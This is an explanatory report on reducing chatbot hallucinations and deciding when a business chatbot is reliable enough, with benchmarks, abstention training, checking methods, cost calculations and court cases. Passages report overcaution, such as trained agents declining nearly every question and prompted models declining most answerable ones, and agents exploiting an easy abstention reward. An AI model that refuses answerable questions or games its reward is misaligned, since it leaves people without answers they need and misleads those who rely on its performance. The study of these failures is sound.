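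In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, including technical manuals as well as news. Hallucination rates rose, as the company had intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

Those results seem at odds with FACTS Grounding, where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the top four. Different instructions may explain part of the discrepancy. Vectara tells the model not to infer anything and to keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. A reasoning model may be more inclined to draw a sensible conclusion that the article does not state, which would count against it here. The leaderboard also doesn't penalize omissions, so a bland summary that leaves out an important exception can pass. For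 an airline, omitting "except on basic fares" could do as much harm as inventing a rule.

The grader is another possible reason. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* acknowledges limitations in existing detection methods and introduces FaithJudge, a judge model that uses human-labelled examples of hallucinations. The researchers use it for a second leaderboard that covers not only summarising but also answering questions, which is closer to what a support chatbot does.

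Vectara found that hallucination rates were generally higher for longer articles and consistently higher for complex ones. Many current models can accept a whole folder of policy documents in a single prompt, which avoids retrieval errors but gives the model more text to misread. A few well-chosen passages may produce a more faithful answer, as long as they include the one needed to answer the question.

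### Choosing a model for a company's own documents

For a chatbot that answers only from company documents, rankings on memory questions are a poor way to choose a model. The most knowledgeable model may also be faithful to the documents, but that needs a separate test. A cheaper model may do just as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the FACTS document test as often as GPT-5, though it was barely half as accurate from memory.

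A good faithfulness score is not enough either. FACTS Grounding only includes requests that the document can answer, and Vectara always supplies an article to summarise. Neither test measures what a model does when a passenger asks about a parrot and the folder covers only dogs. A model's restraint when answering from memory is at best a hint of how it will behave here, even though that restraint seems to carry over to failed searches. An airline therefore needs to know how a candidate model handles questions its folder can't answer as well as those it can.

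### Training a search agent to stop

A search agent is a model that chooses its own search terms, reads the results and searches again until it is ready to answer. Developers often train such agents with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives the agents no reason to abstain when the evidence is missing. A fixed reward for abstaining may instead teach the agent to give up immediately, because replying "not enough information" is much easier than carrying out several searches.

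Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, address this with a method called AWA-RL, for abstention-aware reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining depends on the question:

r = 1 − p^γ − penalty

- p is how often an earlier version of the agent, which never abstained, got this question right. The method treats anything below 5% as 5%.
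- γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstaining less attractive.
- The penalty depends on how often the agent is abstaining overall.

Leaving the penalty aside, suppose the agent's chance of success is still p. Answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 1 − p^γ, so the agent should answer when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. With γ at 1, that means answering when p is above 50%. With γ at 0.2, the threshold falls to about 25%. An agent with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.37 for abstaining and an average of only 0.10 for answering, while one with an 80% chance scores 0.04 for abstaining and an average of 0.80 for answering.

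The penalty protects against the agent declining every question, which other rewards for abstaining can cause. The method uses the values of p to calculate what share of questions the agent should decline. If that share is 20% and the agent declines 60%, it is halfway between the expected rate and declining everything, so the reward for abstaining moves halfway towards −1. On the question with a 10% chance, the reward falls from 0.37 to about −0.32, below the zero for a wrong answer. If the agent declines too rarely, the reward for abstaining rises.

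Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of searches by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. The table shows average results on three sets of questions that each need several facts. The wrong answers and net scores are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
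|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 30 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 30 |

With γ at 0.2, the agent gave 2.3 fewer right answers and 15.7 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a good trade for almost any business. It also gave about four more right answers than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of wrong ones.

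Zhang and colleagues consider 0.2 the best setting, but their preferred measure combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are right, and does not explicitly penalize errors. The stricter setting has a better net score, and there AWA-RL is no better than a fixed reward of 0.6. AWA-RL's advantage is clearest when the developer wants an agent that still answers most questions.

The method made a much bigger difference when the researchers skipped the initial fine-tuning. A fixed reward of only 0.05 then led the agent to decline 99.9% of the questions, while with AWA-RL and γ at 0.2, it declined 25% and got 46% right. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked well for mathematics in Shi and colleagues' experiments but had unpredictable effects here. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent without initial fine-tuning declined 52% of the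 test questions, and the fine-tuned agent declined fewer than 2%.

This is good evidence that a small search agent can learn when to give up, although it comes from one model and one kind of question. The test questions all had known answers, so the agent learned to recognise that its own search had failed. It may not be as good at noticing that a document collection has no answer at all. Zhang and colleagues also warn that tying the reward to past success could make an agent decline more questions about less documented groups and cultures. An airline's chatbot could similarly decline more questions from passengers with unusual needs, such as those travelling with medical equipment, who may most need an answer before they fly.

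## Checking an answer before the user sees it

A business that uses a vendor's model usually can't train it not to answer when evidence is missing, but it can add checks around the model. The cheapest check is a sentence in the prompt, and the most expensive is a person who reads the replies.

### Instructions that state the cost of an error

If a wrong refund rule does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, for example, a deployer can tell the chatbot to answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The instruction adds a few dozen tokens to each question and almost no delay. It works only if the model can estimate its own confidence and compares that estimate with the threshold.

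*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested these steps separately on 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of factual questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The models got 35% to 61% of the questions right when forced to answer, so declining this often lost most of their correct answers. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, which shows that the models were responding to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

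Moon also showed the models a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the same rule. The models still barely responded to the threshold, so poor self-knowledge was not the only cause.

Larger models respond somewhat more to a stated threshold, as Kalai and colleagues showed, but not reliably. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. The leading models in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests hardly ever abstained, even though every prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, including those without a penalty.

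Having software apply the threshold is safer. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into a chance that the answer was right. The software withheld any answer whose chance of being right was below the threshold. When Moon calibrated this check on the test questions themselves, it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia and applied it to another, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. An airline would need to calibrate such a check on its own customers' questions.

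Asking a model to rate its own confidence is less reliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Under the original scoring, 72% of the wrong answers had a rating of 80 or more. Under a provisional rescoring that reclassified some disputed answers, the share was about half.

### Answering twice

A model that is guessing may guess differently the next time. Kalai and colleagues used this idea in their *Nature* experiment, which had three steps:

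1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If not, the system abstains.

They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. The table shows right, wrong and declined answers per 100 questions. The wrong and declined figures are derived from the published accuracy and net scores.

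| Model | One answer | Two answers and a check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its net score rose from 43 to 52. It lost 10 right answers and avoided 19 wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5 lost only 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5's results changed least. It already declined a third of the questions without the check, and the check missed about two thirds of its errors, compared with about one third for the other models.

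Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule in the prompt. These are the net scores with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Question only | Rule stated | Two answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule helped Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as answering twice, and it cost almost nothing. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, answering twice helped more.

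Always abstaining beat all four unaided models at penalties of 3 and 9. The two-answer check helps at both penalties, but not enough at 9. Based on the first table, Gemini 3 Pro with the check would score 34 at a penalty of 3 and about −20 at a penalty of 9, where the other three models would also score below zero. A chatbot answering easier questions, such as ones about baggage, should do better.

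The method roughly doubles the cost of each answer and adds a third call for the check. *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code, lists what each model cost across five versions of the test. By those figures, each checked question cost about 0.7 cents with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.4 cents with Grok 4. The notes list GPT-5.2 where the paper names GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 results.

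The system can generate the two answers at the same time, so the user waits for the slower one and then for the check. The chatbot also can't display its reply word by word, because the reply may still fail the check.

### Semantic entropy

More answers give a finer measure of disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model each question ten times and used another language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "€40" and "The fee is 40 euros" count as one. The simplest version of semantic entropy then needs only the share of answers in each group, p:

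SE = −Σ p ln p

It is zero if all the answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. Suppose a passenger asks what it costs to cancel a flexible ticket, and the model answers from memory. If six answers say €40, three say €25 and one says it is free, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The deployer chooses a cut-off, ideally by trying several on questions with known answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results would be:

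| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ten say €40 | 0 | Sent |
| Nine say €40, one says €25 | 0.33 | Sent |
| Six say €40, three say €25, one says it is free | 0.90 | Withheld |
| Ten say €25 | 0 | Sent |

The correct fee is €40, so the last row is an error that the method cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues said that the method detects only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not errors a model makes consistently.

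Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes caused false alarms. When a model gave a launch date as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the model as uncertain.

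*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) estimates that such sampling takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer and adds a delay of seconds. Long replies take even more computation, because the software has to split them into claims, write questions about each claim and collect several answers to every question.

Later results vary widely. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports 0.78 on base models but 0.51 after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This drop can't be a general rule, because Farquhar and colleagues' models were also instruction-tuned. The result probably depends on how many of a model's errors are consistent.

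Semantic entropy also becomes a weaker signal of error within a long reply. Once a model has made a false claim, it may generate further claims as if the first were true. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the run. The four small Qwen models tested made nearly four times as many of these follow-on errors as initial ones.

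### When a model repeats the same falsehood

Checks based on disagreement assume that a model's errors vary. The shares below are estimates of how often errors repeat instead, calculated from the published figures of several experiments. Each experiment used its own definition of a repeated error.

| Questions | Model | What counts as repeated | Share of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Passed the two-answer check | About a third |
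| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5 | Passed the two-answer check | About two thirds |
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4.1 | At least 80% of 50 answers agreed | About 70% |
| Financial documents | Qwen3-8B | All 8 answers agreed | About 63% |
| Financial documents | Llama 3.1 8B | All 8 answers agreed | About 13% |

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 77% of the science questions, and its answer was wrong on 48% of those. The questions were very hard and offered only four options, which makes agreement on a wrong answer more likely. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on two sets of financial questions. Unanimous wrong answers made up 19% of all Qwen3-8B's answers and 5% of Llama's on the first set, and 4% to 7% for all three models tested on the second, easier set.

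Whether errors recur also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on a test of common misconceptions persisted when the prompt changed, while errors on a medical test were much more random. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models the same mortgage tasks with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to fail the second version if it had failed the first, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The paper attributes this to stable false beliefs, though some tasks are presumably just harder than others.

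Larger models may not make repeated errors less common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. As models grew, their inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors, which is roughly chance level, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors.

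A second model can catch some of the errors that the first model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. However, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. A second model also doesn't help when both models read the same outdated page.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

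If the chatbot answers from documents, software can check its reply against them. The checker receives the retrieved passages, the question and the finished reply, and estimates whether the passages support the reply. LettuceDetect, for example, is a small model trained on replies in which people had marked the unsupported words, and it can show which part of a new reply is unsupported.

Rathmayr and colleagues built a checker that uses a separate open model as a reader. The reader processes the passages, question and reply once without writing anything, and a simple classifier turns its internal activity into a probability that the reply is unsupported. Because the checker needs only text, it also works on replies from closed commercial models. The researchers trained it on 15,090 labelled replies and tested it on 2,700 others:

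| Checker | AUROC | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 0.86 | 81 |
| Reader with 3 billion parameters | 0.88 | 60 |
| Reader with 14 billion parameters | 0.89 | 198 |
| The 14-billion reader and LettuceDetect together | 0.92 | At least 198 |

The delays are short enough for a live chat, though they assume a data-centre graphics processor. Reading the internal activity also worked far better than asking the same readers outright whether any part of the reply was unsupported, which gave AUROCs from 0.42 to 0.73.

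These scores may not carry over to a business's own system. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) retested 22 detectors in *PARALLAX*, most of which use a model's internal activity or repeated answers. On 500 replies from the same collection that Rathmayr and colleagues used, none did significantly better than chance. The researchers had only about 400 replies for training, which may explain much of the difference. They also found that four of six popular test sets put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, a program that only compared wording scored 0.98, so a vendor's high score on such a test is weak evidence that its detector works.

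Claim checkers miss the same kinds of errors as faithfulness tests. They pass an outdated fee if an old page supports it, and they can pass a reply that leaves out an exception.

### Signals from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If the deployer hosts an open model, a probe can check each word as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name or date as supported or not. The probes learned to predict those labels from the activity at each token.

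On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It caught 72% of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that similar probes added at most 7 milliseconds to the about 4.3 seconds it took to write the answer.

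For short answers, a probe may not be worth building. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its own output detected errors at least as well as probes in all but the smallest models. Obeso and colleagues' results partly support this. On trivia, a simple measure of Llama 3.1 8B's uncertainty beat their basic probe, 0.94 to 0.92, but on long answers the probe did better, 0.85 to 0.74. Unlike output confidence, probes can also raise a warning before the model writes anything, which a deployer could use to start a search.

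When Obeso and colleagues stopped the model on SimpleQA whenever the probe raised an alarm, they lost about half of the correct answers in achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use. The probes also look for invented items, so they can miss a false connection between real ones, such as a real fee attached to the wrong type of ticket. The labels were imperfect as well. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

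A business that uses a closed model through an API can't see the model's internal activity. It could instead pass the finished text through an open model with a probe, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked nearly as well on text from other models. But it would then have to run a second model, and it couldn't check each word as it appears.

### Human review

A person can check the replies that software flags, or every reply on a subject such as refunds. The system holds the reply and shows the reviewer the question, the draft and the source passages. The reviewer approves the draft, corrects it or answers the customer directly. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends layers of safeguards of this general kind for medicine, to reduce rather than eliminate risk.

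The workload for human reviewers depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain an error, and a checker catches 70% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It will flag 35 bad replies and 95 good ones, and the other 15 bad replies will reach customers without review. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged reply, the 130 reviews will take more than four hours, and nearly three quarters of that time will go to replies with no errors.

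False alarms become a bigger problem as the chatbot improves. Rathmayr and colleagues' largest checker had an overall F1 score of 0.76, which combines the share of bad replies caught with the share of alarms that were justified. The score fell to about 0.40 on the two models that gave unsupported replies only about 10% of the time. A reviewer who keeps approving good replies may also start to skim.

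Human review delays a reply by minutes, or until the next morning if nobody is on duty. That may be acceptable for a disputed refund, but not for a passenger at the gate. Reviewers also need the current rules, not just the passages the chatbot used.

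## How reliable is reliable enough for a given business use

Checks reduce false answers but don't eliminate them, so a business has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. That depends on the use as well as the error rate. A chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time may be fine for suggesting hotels, but not for telling passengers whether they can bring an oxygen cylinder on board. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models* that regulators and researchers rely too heavily on accuracy as the benchmark and so misdiagnose the harm hallucinations do.

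A useful definition is that a system is reliable enough for a given use if it costs less than the best alternative, counting the harm its errors cause. The system is the whole product, including the documents, the checks and the staff who take over when the chatbot declines to answer. The alternative might be a call centre, a page on the company's website or no service at all.

How reliable a chatbot needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much it costs to pass a question to staff, how likely someone is to notice an error in time, and how well people do the job now.

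### Two models and a call centre

Suppose an airline has tried two models on its customers' questions. Model A gets 80% right and 12% wrong, and abstains on 8%. Model B gets 70% right and 3% wrong, and abstains on 27%. When a model abstains, the question goes to the call centre, where answering it costs $4. Assume for now that staff never make mistakes and that running either model costs almost nothing.

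If a wrong answer costs W dollars, the cost of 100 questions is:

- Model A: 12W + 8 × 4 = 12W + 32
- Model B: 3W + 27 × 4 = 3W + 108
- Staff only: 100 × 4 = 400

Model A is cheaper than model B when 12W + 32 < 3W + 108, or when W is below about $8.40. Model B is cheaper than staff when 3W + 108 < 400, or when W is below about $97. Above $97, the airline is better off without a chatbot.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Staff only | Cheapest |
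|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $92 | $123 | $400 | Model A |
| $20 | $272 | $168 | $400 | Model B |
| $50 | $632 | $258 | $400 | Model B |
| $120 | $1,472 | $468 | $400 | Staff |

At $50 an error, model A costs more than twice as much as model B, and more than having no chatbot. A buyer who looked only at their net scores, 68 and 67, would think the two models equally good.

Model A passes 19 fewer questions to staff than model B, which saves the airline $76. It gives 10 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. Since barely half of these extra answers are right, they are worth having only if mistakes cost the airline little.

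The same reasoning applies to a single reply. If a draft answer has a probability p of being right, sending it costs (1 − p)W on average, while passing the question to staff costs $4. The chatbot should therefore answer only when

p > 1 − 4/W

If an error costs $50, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 92% confident. This is again the threshold t = L/(1 + L), where L is the net loss from a wrong answer divided by the $4 that a right answer saves. A wrong answer also saves $4, so its net loss is $46 and L is 46/4, or 11.5.

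Model B is right on 70 of the 73 questions it answers. That average of 96% is well above the threshold, but individual answers may fall below it. If some are only 60% likely to be right, the airline would still save money by sending those to staff, provided it has a calibrated confidence measure to identify them.

### When staff make mistakes too

Call-centre staff do make mistakes, of course. Suppose they get a share s of questions wrong, and that their errors cost as much as the chatbot's. Each question they handle then costs 4 + sW instead of $4:

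- Model A: 12W + 8(4 + sW)
- Model B: 3W + 27(4 + sW)
- Staff only: 100(4 + sW)

Model A is now cheaper than model B when W is below 76/(9 − 19s), and model B is cheaper than staff when W is below 292/(3 − 73s).

| Staff error rate | Model A is cheapest below | Staff are cheapest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.44 | $97 |
| 1% | $8.63 | $129 |
| 2% | $8.82 | $190 |
| 3% | $9.02 | $360 |
| 5% | $9.44 | Never |

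Accounting for staff errors hardly changes the choice between the two models, but it greatly changes the case for having a chatbot at all. Model B is wrong on 3 of the 73 questions it answers, or 4.1%. If staff would get more than 4.1% of those same questions wrong, model B is a better choice than staff, however expensive an error is.

A fair comparison tests the chatbot and the staff on the same questions. The chatbot probably answers the easy questions and passes the hard ones to staff, who may be almost perfect on the easy ones. If an airline compared the chatbot's error rate on easy questions with its staff's error rate on all questions, the chatbot would look better than it should. Few companies know their staff's error rate on either set, so they would have to grade some recorded calls against the answer key used for the chatbot.

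An employee's errors and a chatbot's may also have different consequences. An experienced employee may notice a caller's misunderstanding and correct it before the call ends. A chatbot's reply is in writing, so a customer can keep a screenshot.

### Errors that somebody notices

A false answer does little harm if the reader spots it. Suppose an unnoticed error costs $150, while a noticed one costs only the $4 call that puts it right. If customers notice a share d of the errors, the average cost of a wrong answer is

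W = 4d + 150(1 − d)

When customers notice 98% of errors, W is about $7 and model A is cheapest. When they notice half, W is $77 and model B is cheapest. When they notice 10%, W is about $135 and, if staff make no mistakes, the airline shouldn't use either model.

Programmers can make good use of models that guess a lot because they can run the code and see if it fails. But a passenger who reads a chatbot's made-up refund rule usually finds out only when the refund doesn't arrive.

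Most people don't seem to check AI answers. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, quotes a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figure that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC took the figure from one AI developer, and it covers AI use in general. Some people who don't check will also already know that an answer is wrong. Still, an airline should probably assume that its customers will miss most errors unless it has evidence that they don't.

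### Rare but expensive errors

An average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 wrong answers cost $5 each and the other costs $20,000, perhaps because a passenger with a medical condition followed bad advice. The average cost of a wrong answer is about $25, which makes model B the right choice.

The airline would have trouble discovering this, though. If it tested model A on 500 questions, it would see about 60 wrong answers, with only about a 6% chance that any of them was a $20,000 error. It would most likely conclude that errors cost $5 and choose model A. As Reiter argued about medical summaries, the severity of errors can matter more than their number, and here counting errors would lead the airline to choose the wrong model.

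The remedy is to sort questions, before looking at any results, by the harm a wrong answer could cause. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions are about baggage, where an error costs $5, and 10 are about refunds, where an error costs $100. For simplicity, assume that each model has the same error rate on both subjects and that staff make no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|
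| Model A for everything | $206 |
| Model B for everything | $152 |
| Model A for baggage, staff for refunds | $123 |

The average error costs $14.50, so a buyer using that figure would pick model B. Splitting the questions costs about a fifth less and keeps the chatbot away from refunds, the expensive subject. But it depends on the software recognising a refund question even when the passenger doesn't use the word "refund".

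For the most serious questions, the calculation mainly shows that a chatbot should not answer. If an error costs $20,000 and a handover costs $4, the confidence threshold is 99.98%, and no test an airline could realistically run would show that a chatbot meets it. An average is also the wrong guide if a single error could bankrupt the company or kill someone, because savings on baggage questions don't make up for either.

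### Who has paid for false answers

So far, W has included all the harm an error causes, whoever suffers it. A company is more likely to count only its own costs. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known case about a customer-service chatbot, shows how much the two figures can differ.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to the real policy, which excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within days and did not get the discount.

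In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

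The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not describe what reasonable care would involve, so a company can't infer an acceptable error rate from the decision. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff without producing them, so another company with suitable terms might do better. The false rule may not have been a hallucination in the modern sense, since it could have come from a script that somebody wrote. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out.

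Suppose that every wrong answer costs a customer what it cost Moffatt, but only one misled customer in 100 takes the airline to a tribunal and wins. The airline then pays an average of about C$8.12 per wrong answer, not counting staff time spent on disputes. If the dollars in the earlier example are Canadian, that is just low enough to make model A the cheapest choice. If customers' losses are counted as well, a wrong answer costs about C$650, and the airline shouldn't use either model for such questions unless its staff are nearly as unreliable.

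A company should use the second figure, which includes customers' losses. Customers can't easily judge a chatbot's reliability before they depend on it, and a calculation that leaves out their losses will favour guessing. Lawsuits only partly correct this, because few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

The people harmed may not be customers. On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never happened. It had mixed in information about other companies unconnected to the publisher.

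The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, not search results, and that Google was directly liable for them. It rejected the argument that users could check the links, because the overview was complete in itself and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its purpose if users had to check every link. They also thought Google could have compared the overview with the pages it drew on, as the claim checkers sold to businesses do.

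In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) treats the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Air Canada lost because it had been careless, but fault is irrelevant under this theory, so a company in Google's position could have to stop making the statement even if it had been careful.

The publisher and its subsidiary won an interim injunction against most of the statements rather than damages. Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. The court did not decide whether a company's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The ruling concerns damage to a business's reputation, so it does not directly cover an airline that misstates its own fees. It would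 be more relevant if the airline's chatbot made a false claim about a hotel or a competitor.

In court filings, the consequences of hallucinations have mostly fallen on the user. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations. Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. A copy from May listed 1,455 in all, so the total grew by half in about five months.

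We can't calculate a hallucination rate from that count, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI and got right, and the database leaves out false citations that no court noticed. Part of the growth may reflect courts looking harder. But the count does show that thousands of people trusted a citation they could have looked up. Riana Pfefferkorn's 2025 analysis of the database, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the US cases. These users are the least able to tell a real precedent from an invented one, and they have the most to lose if the judge stops believing them.

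US regulators have not yet settled who should pay. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it was seeking information from both companies about possible consumer protection violations. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Neither report mentions a finding or names false answers as a subject of the inquiry. The demand for marketing materials is the most likely to involve reliability, because the agency can act against companies that mislead their users.

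The FTC addresses accuracy more specifically in a separate proposal, its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July. Under the proposal, the FTC would treat a company as probably deceptive if it deliberately steered its model away from the accurate answers users expect. The FTC's announcement (2026) focused on companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. Steptoe notes that the proposal does not suggest that hallucinations alone break the law.

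A company that uses a vendor's chatbot in good faith therefore faces little risk from this proposal as it stands. Its own advertising is a greater risk. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI initiatives largely dealt with allegedly deceptive claims about what AI products could do. An airline that promised "instant, accurate answers" from model A would be making a claim of that kind. A small-print warning may not help much, since Steptoe reads the proposal as suggesting that general disclaimers are unlikely to change what consumers reasonably expect.

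### The same false answer for everyone

A chatbot with an outdated page can mislead everyone who asks, while an employee who misremembers a rule misleads only their own callers. If 1,000 passengers a month ask what it costs to cancel a flexible ticket, and the chatbot quotes the old fee of €25 instead of €40, honouring that answer would cost the airline €15,000 a month.

Identical errors can cost a business more than the same number of scattered errors because they arrive together. Clustering would not change the average cost if every error cost the same, but a thousand customers with screenshots of the same wrong answer have a reason to bring a claim together, and a newspaper has a reason to write about them. A business should therefore estimate how bad its worst month could be, as well as the average cost of an error.

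One advantage of identical errors is that a single report can be enough to fix them all. Even if only 2% of misled customers complain, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the first 100 will. Scattered errors are harder to get rid of because correcting one doesn't fix the others.

This helps only if someone acts on the complaint. Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November 2022 and sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted the chatbot's words were misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form. The publishers say a search eight days later still produced much the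 same overview.

The calculation should include the time between the first complaint and the correction. With 1,000 questions a month, correcting the chatbot's answer about the cancellation fee within a day of the first complaint would limit the harm to a few dozen more customers, while taking three months would add about 3,000.

### Whether customers will put up with "I don't know"

Model B is the cheapest choice over most of the range in the example, but it abstains on more than a quarter of questions. Customers who don't get an answer may go to a competitor whose chatbot always gives one.

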